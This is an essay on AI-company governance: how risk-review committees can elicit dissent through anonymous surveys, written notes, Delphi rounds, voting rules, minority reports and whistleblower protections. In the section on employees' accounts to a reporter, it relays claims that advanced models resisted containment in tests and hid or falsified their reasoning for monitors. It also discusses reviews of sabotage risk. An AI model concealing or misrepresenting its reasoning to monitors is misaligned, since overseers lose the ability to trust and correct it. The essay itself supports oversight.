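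The unanimous "no" is weaker evidence than it sounds. Even if the 16 were a random sample, a standard 95% confidence interval would allow up to 21% of the whole staff to think the answer was "yes". Anthropic also counted a missing response as a "no". This hardly matters statistically, but someone with an unwelcome opinion might well leave a question blank, and Asch's experiments suggest that even one dissenter matters to the people who hear the result.

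METR also objected to how Anthropic had framed the survey, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when the tools had made them 19% slower. People can therefore misjudge a model even without pressure from an employer. METR recommended a wider choice of answers, which would let respondents say they thought full automation was unlikely but possible.

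None of METR's criticisms shows that staff hid their opinions. Most experts outside Anthropic would probably have answered "no" as well. But staff could have given the same 16 answers whether they were answering honestly or under pressure.

Anonymity matters especially if the company wants to follow up. An interviewer who knows who gave each answer can ask a respondent to explain it, and may find that the respondent misread the question. But if the company goes back only to people who gave the awkward answer, corrections can only reduce the number of awkward answers, and staff will learn which answer leads to a meeting. A fair follow-up would question some of the people who said "no" just as closely. Anthropic could test for pressure directly by randomly assigning half the respondents to an anonymous form and comparing the two sets of answers.

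### What employees told a reporter

Some AI company employees have given a much gloomier view on condition of anonymity. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies, who said many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. The sources said some models were hard or impossible to contain in internal tests, and the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for their monitors. Some insiders thought researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

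The report seems to show the gap between private and public opinion that critics of open voting expect, but the evidence is limited. Anthropic alone has about 5,300 employees, so two dozen people could be well under 1% of the two companies' staff, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. The doubters may also have spoken up at work. Mills describes debates inside the companies about whether to release future models or train them at all, so at least some employees had raised the subject with colleagues.

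Senior people have also voiced similar fears under their own names. Anthropic's alignment lead wrote publicly in September that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development. Evidently, at least people near the top of these companies can say that AI is dangerous and keep their jobs.

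The anonymous sources added criticism of their bosses. Some feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought they had lost touch with how serious the risks were. Employees can warn about AI in general without criticizing anyone in the room, but if they call a launch a mistake, they are criticizing the person who planned it. An employee may therefore feel free to discuss catastrophe over lunch but hesitate to vote against a particular model.

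OpenAI replied to Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. It also said that it might slow down or hold back, even at a cost, and that it had delayed early training of a recent model to improve security. These replies are relevant to whether executives listen, but they don't show whether employees feel safe disagreeing with them.

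### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Recent firings had given OpenAI's employees reason to wonder whether voicing doubts was safe. On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three people: Tomek Korbak, its contact for the outside evaluators of the Hugging Face break-in; Mikita Balesni, who had worked on OpenAI's own investigation of the break-in; and Jasmine Wang, a program manager on the safety team.

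OpenAI said in a public statement that a thorough investigation had found that the three violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). It also denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It did not link the dismissals to the break-in or to METR, which had investigated the break-in at OpenAI's request.

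The three published a four-page letter on October 8 and gave separate accounts on social media. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him verbally, not in writing, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Wang wrote that OpenAI had accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department had not finished doing so.

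Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor. The letter said he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. They denied leaking concerns about monitoring GPT-6 Astra to The Information, which published an article on the subject on September 1.

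Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't published the specific violations and the researchers are defending themselves in their accounts. A company with dangerous technical secrets needs to control who shares them, and someone can sincerely care about safety and still break a reasonable rule. But if Korbak's account of the conversation is accurate, OpenAI fired him over contact with the outside investigators it had assigned him to help.

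One of the researchers' fears was that OpenAI might use their dismissal to end or sharply limit METR's work there. That has not happened, and in November the company named METR as one of its four embedded assessors. But the strict rules on whom assessors may talk to suggest that the company still treats conversations between its staff and outsiders as a risk.

The effect on the remaining staff depends on why they think the three were fired, which the company's explanation leaves unclear. The letter said that the dismissals and the messages about them were making employees afraid to speak. Wang warned that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next. An employee who thinks there is only a one-in-four chance that OpenAI fired the three for being difficult may still avoid outside evaluators, sensitive documents and arguments with executives if she can't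 tell which actions were forbidden. A detailed explanation of the violations would let her avoid the forbidden actions and keep arguing, although OpenAI may have had legal or privacy reasons for not giving one.

There is no sign that any of the three lost a job because of a committee vote. A secret ballot would not have protected them, because their work required them to share evidence and explain problems to people who knew who they were. A reviewer also gets most of her influence from doing this in the weeks before a verdict. Unless she has a protected channel for reporting concerns, she can hide her vote from her managers much more easily than her questions.

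## Procedures that bring out minority objections

A reviewer's questions can do more good than her vote, but only if her colleagues hear them. The member with the most important fact often doesn't know that only she has it, and a secret ballot won't help her find out.

### Facts that only one member knows

In 1985, psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four to choose the best of several candidates. When every member had all the information, 83% of groups chose correctly. In other groups, Stasser and Titus gave some facts to only one member, so that each person's information favored a worse candidate. Together, the members of these groups still had every fact, but only 18% of the groups chose correctly. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile.

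Coffeng, Van Steenbergen and colleagues (2021), in *Quality of group decisions by board members*, ran a similar test with 141 paid board members of Dutch nonprofits. Groups of three had to choose a manager. Each member's sheet listed four good points and two bad ones for each of candidates A and C, and three of each for candidate B. All three sheets listed the same good points for A and C but different bad ones. When the sheets were combined, B had seven good points and three bad ones, and A and C each had four good and six bad.

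Eight people who saw the complete lists all preferred B. Only 8 of the 42 groups that reached a decision chose B, fewer than if they had chosen at random. The groups were still fairly confident that they were right and satisfied with how they had decided.

A risk committee could underestimate a risk if its members don't share the problems they each know about. Suppose all nine members have read about four reassuring results in the summary of a Safeguards Report, and six of them each know of a different problem through their own work. Each of those six weighs four reassuring results against one problem, although the committee collectively knows of six.

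Discussion alone may not bring out minority objections, because people mostly discuss what everyone already knows. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) reports an experiment in which groups mentioned 79% of the facts that all members had and 55% of the facts that only some had. More people can bring up a widely known fact, and groups also repeated such facts more often.

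A 2012 meta-analysis of 65 studies by Lu, Yuan and McLeod examined groups with a hidden profile, meaning that the facts needed to find the best answer were split among members. These groups were about eight times less likely to find that answer than groups whose members all had full information. Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues (2021) report in *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* that groups decided better when they pooled more of their members' unique facts, with a correlation of 0.56. An earlier meta-analysis of 72 studies, Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch's *Information Sharing and Team Performance*, found that structured discussion increased sharing. It also found that members shared less when they differed more from one another, which is a problem for a committee that needs both a biologist and a hacker.

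Lightle, Kagel and Arkes offered money for choosing the best candidate, but groups still did worse than guessing. Getting every fact into the open isn't enough either. In Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt's *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, participants read a discussion that contained all the information, but hardly any changed to the best candidate. People tend to rate a fact as more important if it supports what they already think.

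Real disagreement helped more. In Schulz-Hardt's experiment, 7% of three-person groups found the right answer when all members began with the same wrong preference, compared with 26% when they began with different wrong preferences and 62% when one member began with the right one. A single dissenter helped about as much as three-way disagreement. Groups that disagreed also talked longer, about 26 minutes instead of 15.

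These experiments probably exaggerate the danger for AI reviewers, who have weeks to read the documents and can keep them open during a meeting. Coffeng's board members had ten minutes to memorize a sheet and fifteen to decide. But a Safeguards Report is much longer than a list of ten points, and nobody tells reviewers that one answer is correct.

### Writing before talking

The quickest remedy is for members to write down their views before they discuss the case. In Deutsch and Gerard's conformity experiment, people who did this gave way to the group far less often. Writing down their views would take each member only a few hours and give the committee a record of what people thought before the chair spoke.

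However, someone who has written "safe to release" may then read every new fact as support for it. It is probably better for members to write down what they know, for and against release, and to keep their verdicts private until the committee has discussed everyone's facts. Nicholson and colleagues describe two experiments by Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt that support this order. When people didn't know what the others in their group preferred, 61% solved a hidden profile, compared with 28% of those who did know. In face-to-face groups, 40% solved it if they exchanged facts before preferences, and 7% if they exchanged preferences first.

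The committee can vote simultaneously and have members explain their votes afterward, as American drug panels do. But people mostly defend a position they have already stated, as in Tetlock's experiments, so a member's reasons are more useful if colleagues can read them before voting.

### Delphi rounds

The Delphi method lets members exchange reasons without a meeting. They send their estimates and reasons to an organizer, who circulates them without names, and everyone then revises their estimates. Most Delphi exercises repeat this two or three times. Nobody has to contradict a senior colleague in person, and members can change their minds without embarrassment.

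Researchers at the RAND Corporation, which advised the US Air Force, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. In an early trial, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs an enemy would need to cut American arms production by a given amount. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and their last from 167 to 360. Nobody could check whether the later estimates were more accurate.

Later studies used questions with known answers. In a 1999 review, Rowe and Wright counted twelve studies in which Delphi was more accurate than combining people's first estimates, two in which it was less accurate, and two ties. Compared with ordinary discussion, Delphi was more accurate in five studies and less accurate in one, with two ties. Most of this research was on forecasts and factual estimates, so it is only a rough guide to how Delphi would work for AI risk.

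A committee needs its reviewers' reasons as well as their estimates. Suppose eight reviewers put the chance that a model is too risky at between 2% and 8%, and the ninth puts it at 40%. With a cutoff of 10%, the median estimate supports release, and a committee that looked only at the median would not learn why one member disagreed. If she writes that staff ran an important test on an older version of the model, the others can check whether they did. The median would rise above 10% only if four of her colleagues raised their own estimates above 10%.

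Delphi can also create pressure to conform, because a member who sees she is far from the median may move toward it only to avoid standing out. Two rounds are probably enough for a risk review. The organizer could show the reasons before the numbers.

### Assigned critics and real ones

Many organizations appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the plan, whatever that person's own view. This seems ideal because nobody can blame the critic for doing an assigned job.

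The psychologist Charlan Nemeth compared people asked to play devil's advocate with people who believed what they argued. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes her experiment, in which participants considered how much compensation to award in a legal case. Each participant learned that other members of the group shared her preference for a low award. In some groups, one member argued for a high award, either because he believed in it or because the experimenter had asked him to. Nemeth's team had written the arguments in advance, so they were identical in both cases.

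Afterward the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a real dissenter thought more about both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate came up with more arguments for the view they already held. In a second experiment, real dissent also led to more and better solutions than any of three versions of devil's advocacy. Nemeth told Behavioral Scientist, in *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, that you can't really argue with someone who is only pretending to disagree, and that people stop trying because there is nobody to persuade.

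The evidence on assigned critics is mixed. *Uncovering hidden profiles* (Waddell, Roberto and Yoon, 2013) found that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed freely, but also had more personal conflict. Coffeng and colleagues gave half of their groups a discussion procedure, which was either to assign each candidate an advocate or to fill in a table of pros and cons. Three of the 21 groups with a procedure chose the best candidate, compared with five of the 21 without one. The difference could easily be chance, but the groups with a procedure felt that they had weighed the pros and cons better, so a well-run meeting could also give a company false confidence in its decision.

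An assigned critic is better than no critic, but a committee should first look for someone who really has doubts. It can also give everyone the critic's job by holding a premortem, in which members imagine that their decision has gone badly wrong and explain why. Nicholson and colleagues tested an exercise of this kind and found that groups shared more information and made better hiring decisions. A premortem also gives a nervous member an excuse to mention a problem she has noticed, because everyone has to name one.

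### When one "no" can stop a release

Requiring a unanimous vote can lead people to vote against their own doubts, even though it looks like the strongest protection for a minority. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) shows this in a model of a jury where each juror has some evidence of her own and wants the right verdict. If conviction must be unanimous, one juror's vote changes the verdict only when all the others vote to convict. A juror with doubts can therefore reason that if her vote matters, everybody else must have seen signs of guilt and she is probably wrong, so she votes to convict. If other jurors reason the same way, their votes no longer reflect the evidence they saw.

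Suppose all nine members of a review committee must approve a model before release. Half of the models they review are too risky, and each member's own evidence points the right way 70% of the time. A member who sees a warning sign knows that her "no" changes the outcome only if the other eight vote "yes". If those eight vote on their own evidence, their eight good signs and her one bad sign make it 99.7% likely that the model is safe.

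Everyone can't follow that reasoning all the time, or the votes would contain no evidence at all. Suppose a member who sees a warning votes "yes" anyway with probability *s*. She then votes "yes" on a safe model with probability 0.7 + 0.3*s*, and on a risky one with probability 0.3 + 0.7*s*. With *A* and *R* again as the costs of a false approval and a false rejection, the model settles where a member with a warning has no reason to prefer either vote:

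0.3 × (0.7 + 0.3*s*)^8 × *R* = 0.7 × (0.3 + 0.7*s*)^8 × *A*.

If the two errors are equally bad, *s* is 0.77, so members ignore about three-quarters of their warnings. It falls to 0.36 if a false approval is nine times as bad. For each case, the table compares the unanimity rule with a suitable lower threshold, under which members do best to vote on their own evidence.

| Cost of a false approval | "Yes" votes needed | Risky models approved | Safe models blocked |
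|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to a false rejection | 5 of 9 | 10% | 10% |
| Equal to a false rejection | 9 of 9 | 20% | 48% |
| Nine times a false rejection | 6 of 9 | 2.5% | 27% |
| Nine times a false rejection | 9 of 9 | 0.5% | 85% |

When the errors are equally bad, unanimity doubles the false approvals and blocks far more safe models. When a false approval is much worse, unanimity reduces false approvals but blocks 85% of safe models, and total harm is still nearly twice as high as with six votes. A company probably wouldn't keep a rule like that for long.

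Adding members doesn't solve the problem. *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg* explains that when a verdict must be unanimous, the chance of convicting an innocent person never falls to zero, however large the jury.

The model shouldn't be taken too literally. Its jurors don't talk to one another, and *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) shows that if they can, or if a split jury leads to a new trial, honest voting can make sense again. Unanimity then does better than any other rule. In *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen, 2002), Feddersen said that unanimity seemed to encourage discussion less than people had thought. In a laboratory test by Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey in 2000, many people did vote against their own evidence under unanimity, but the groups still wrongly convicted less often than under majority rule.

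Under a unanimity rule, one member can be solely responsible for canceling a launch, which gives her colleagues a strong reason to pressure her until she gives in.

Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2018), in *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule*, propose a compromise in which members can vote "yes", "no" or "veto". A proposal passes if it has a majority and nobody vetoes it. A member with mild doubts can vote "no" without single-handedly blocking the proposal, so her vote counts when the evidence is evenly split. She can save the veto for a flaw she is sure of. In their model, this rule does better than the usual unanimity rules. Their 2015 article for the World Economic Forum reports that laboratory experiments supported a closely related rule, unanimity with the option to abstain.

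A unanimous approval can itself also be a warning sign. *When Consensus Acquits* argues that unanimity can make an honest panel look like a captured one, and cites the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, as an institution whose rules took this into account. Suppose one committee in ten is captured and approves everything nine to nothing, while the rest have the honest members described above, who vote independently on their own evidence. Honest committees would then be unanimous so rarely that 85% of unanimous approvals would come from captured ones. An eight-to-one approval would be far more reassuring, since it could only come from an honest committee.

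This result depends on the case being hard. If honest members were right 95% of the time, only 26% of unanimous approvals would come from captured committees. Honest members may also agree because they have discussed the case with each other. The most useful views to check are therefore the ones members wrote down before the discussion. If all nine were confident about a difficult model, someone outside the committee should read the file.

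### NASA's recorded dissent

A minority report doesn't stop a decision, but it ensures that the decision-maker knows about the objection. NASA learned how easily objections could get lost when the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in 2003, killing seven astronauts. A piece of foam from the fuel tank had damaged a wing at launch. Engineers had asked for pictures of the wing during the flight, but managers had not obtained them.

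In June 2006, NASA's leaders met to decide whether the shuttle Discovery was ready to fly STS-121. The agency had removed some of the foam from the shuttle's fuel tank, but the foam around a set of brackets hadn't been redesigned and could also break off. Bryan O'Connor, the head of safety, and Christopher Scolese, the chief engineer, both recorded their objections to launching. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. He argued that waiting would squeeze the remaining flights into less time and could create worse pressure later.

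O'Connor and Scolese didn't appeal. They thought the foam threatened the shuttle more than the crew, because astronauts who found damage could stay on the International Space Station until they were rescued. NASA made their objection public before the launch. Discovery took off on July 4 and landed safely on July 17.

The safe landing is little evidence that Griffin was right, because even if the chance of losing the shuttle had been one in fifty, it would still have come back 98% of the time. The written record is useful because it shows what each side believed before anyone knew the outcome. It shows that the two sides disagreed about how much risk to the shuttle was acceptable, but both relied on the space station as a refuge. An AI company that overruled its reviewers could use a similar record to find out which safeguard everyone was counting on.

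NASA's management rules now let people agree with a decision, disagree but support it, or disagree and file a formal dissent. If someone files a dissent, both sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations, and the document goes to the next level of management. Requiring both sides to agree on the facts is a good idea because it prevents the majority from describing the objection in a way that makes it look silly.

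Neither man's career seems to have suffered. Scolese became NASA's associate administrator the following year and was its acting head for part of 2009. But both were among the agency's most senior officials, and questioning the launch was their job. A junior engineer might have had a very different experience.

### Two published reviews at Anthropic

AI companies have published little that resembles a minority report. The closest example is a review by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, which Anthropic published in October 2025 with its pilot report on sabotage and a review by METR. Both sets of reviewers accepted the report's conclusion but criticized parts of its argument. The writers did not accept every criticism, and Anthropic published the report without waiting for everyone to agree.

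METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes a checklist of assumptions that METR sent Anthropic before publication. One item was whether training had discouraged the model from writing down bad intentions in its reasoning, which could teach it to hide them. Anthropic first replied that this pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that it might not have been, and revised parts of its report.

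This is good evidence that persistent questioning can change what a company believes about its own model. An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed 3 and 9, some of them new. METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report, and Anthropic said it had received no reports that it had broken its policy on sabotage risk.

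METR's check on whether staff privately agreed was much weaker. Anthropic let METR contact employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, but METR had interviewed only one by publication. That person's account matched the company's.

The two reviews also weren't independent. METR received a draft of the internal team's review near the start of its own work, so it may have picked up that team's blind spots as well as its insights. Anthropic could have avoided this with no downside by waiting to share the draft until METR had written down its first conclusions. Even so, other companies should copy the practice of publishing employees' criticism next to the company's report. An employee who knows her criticism will be published this way has more reason to make it good, and the company would find it awkward to delete.

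### Boards and compliance reviews

Some proposals would give the decision to a different body. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) focuses on models that a company uses internally, perhaps for months before any release. It proposes that an internal team run the tests and an independent board decide whether staff may use the model and, if so, which staff and for what. The board could consist of outside experts or, for models that affect national security, government officials. It could consult other experts, audit how staff use the model and receive anonymous reports from employees through an independent service.

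A board would let objectors raise their concerns with someone other than their managers. But in the version with outside experts, the company would still appoint the board. Stix and colleagues note that an outside board may achieve little if others can overrule or disband it.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published rules of twelve AI companies and found that only three gave a board-level committee any part in overseeing risk. OpenAI and the Korean company Naver each scored 90% on this point, Anthropic scored 25%, and the other nine scored 10% or less. The scores cover only written rules, so they don't measure whether a committee has ever disagreed with management.

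In a compliance review, an outside firm checks whether the company followed its own safety rules, without judging whether the rules are good enough. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) point out in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that employees may tell an outsider about problems they haven't raised with senior management. They may also keep quiet because they fear retaliation, or because everybody gains if the company's value rises. The paper suggests private interviews, anonymous surveys and bonuses for compliance as partial remedies.

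In the least demanding version of an external compliance review, an accounting firm reads the company's policies and organization charts, and the company doesn't have to delay anything if the firm finds a breach. That would probably do nothing for a silenced internal reviewer. In the most demanding version, the external reviewers also examine internal systems, and the company delays some of its plans until it complies in key areas. In either version, the firm could privately ask each committee member whether the official record contains her objections, which would cost very little.

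### When the normal channels fail

A reviewer whose objection never reaches the board may have to become a whistleblower. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies about their whistleblowing policies. OpenAI had published its policy, and Google DeepMind pointed to Google's public code of conduct. Anthropic and xAI kept their policies private, and the Chinese company Z.ai declined to answer.

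The reporting policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind covered breaches of the company's safety rules and credible safety concerns even where no rule had been broken, while xAI's covered only breaches of the law. All four companies allowed anonymous reports, but xAI described no technical measures to protect the identity of the person reporting. OpenAI and xAI had no deadlines for dealing with a report, which is a serious gap if a launch is two weeks away. This information comes from the companies' own answers, and a good policy does not prove that staff trust it.

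California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids AI developers to retaliate against employees responsible for managing severe risks if they report a catastrophic danger. Large developers must also offer these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and give those who use it monthly updates on the investigation. The law should cover many people on a risk committee, but it applies only to specific and substantial dangers, and objectors often have only a suspicion and want another test.

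### A procedure for nine reviewers

A committee like OpenAI's SAG could apply these ideas in about three weeks. The numbers below are suggestions, and no company has tried the whole procedure.

The company's board, not its executives, appoints nine members for one fixed three-year term. Three of them work outside the company. Outside members' pay comes from a central pool, and the board must approve any decision about an inside member's pay or job during her term. Each member is responsible for one area of evidence, and everyone knows who is responsible for which area. Nicholson and colleagues cite an experiment in which this knowledge improved discussion and decisions.

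In the first week, members read the full test results and question the staff who ran them. Each member then sends the board's secretary a list of facts for and against release and a private estimate of the risk. In the second week, the secretary circulates the facts without names or estimates. After discussing them, members do two Delphi rounds. If all nine members' first estimates favor release in a difficult case, an outside expert also reads the file.

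In the third week, a volunteer from the committee or an outside assessor who has real doubts presents the case against release. If nobody has doubts, the committee does a premortem. Members then vote at the same time, and approval needs six votes.

Any two members can delay the vote once, for up to two weeks, if they name the test or document they want. Suppose each member objects to 30% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, as in the earlier example of a committee under pressure. If members act independently, the rule would delay 80% of unsafe models and 23% of safe ones. The average safe model would lose about three days. Requiring three members would delay only 54% of unsafe models. Allowing only one delay addresses OpenAI's concern about filibusters.

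Members who disagree with the verdict can write a minority report, and the majority has to answer it in writing. Both documents go to the executives and the board. If the executives overrule the committee, they explain why to the board before the launch.

| Step | What it repairs | What it rests on | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment by the board, with protected pay | Selection and fear for one's job | Field evidence on auditors, who had random assignment and pooled pay; judgment for the rest | Executives lose some control of staffing |
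| Private notes, and facts before opinions | Missed facts and copying | Experiments | A few hours per member |
| Delphi rounds | Deference to senior people | Experiments, mostly on forecasts | Several days |
| A real critic or a premortem | Complacency | Experiments | Some personal friction |
| Simultaneous vote | Copying | Field evidence from drug panels | Almost none |
| Six votes to approve, two to delay | Pressure on a lone objector | Mathematical models and judgment | Delays to safe models |
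| Minority report and reply | Objections that get lost | One NASA case and judgment | Time to write, and possible legal risk |
| Publication | Outsiders' lack of information | Judgment, with one example from Anthropic | Risk of revealing secrets |

Executives and other members cannot see how each member voted, but the secretary keeps a sealed record. The board could open the record after a serious accident. This is a compromise, because complete secrecy would also protect a member who approved a dangerous model to raise the value of her shares. The arrangement works only if members trust the secretary.

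Even in a secret ballot, others can often work out who objected when only nine people vote. Suppose the vote is six to three, and five members tell the chief executive that they voted "yes". If they are telling the truth, three of the other four objected, so she can be 75% confident that any one of them did. Executives should therefore learn only whether the model got the six votes it needed, and receive the objections without the count. The board needs the exact count. The company could publish the verdict, the reasons and any minority report soon after the decision, but publish vote totals only once a year, combined for all reviews.

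Written reasons are harder to disguise than votes. The secretary can rewrite them in a uniform style and require every member to submit at least one concern, so that submitting one doesn't mark anybody as a troublemaker. But if the committee has only one biologist, everyone will know who wrote the paragraph about pathogens. Since she can't be anonymous, her protection has to come from a fixed term and pay that the executives can't change.
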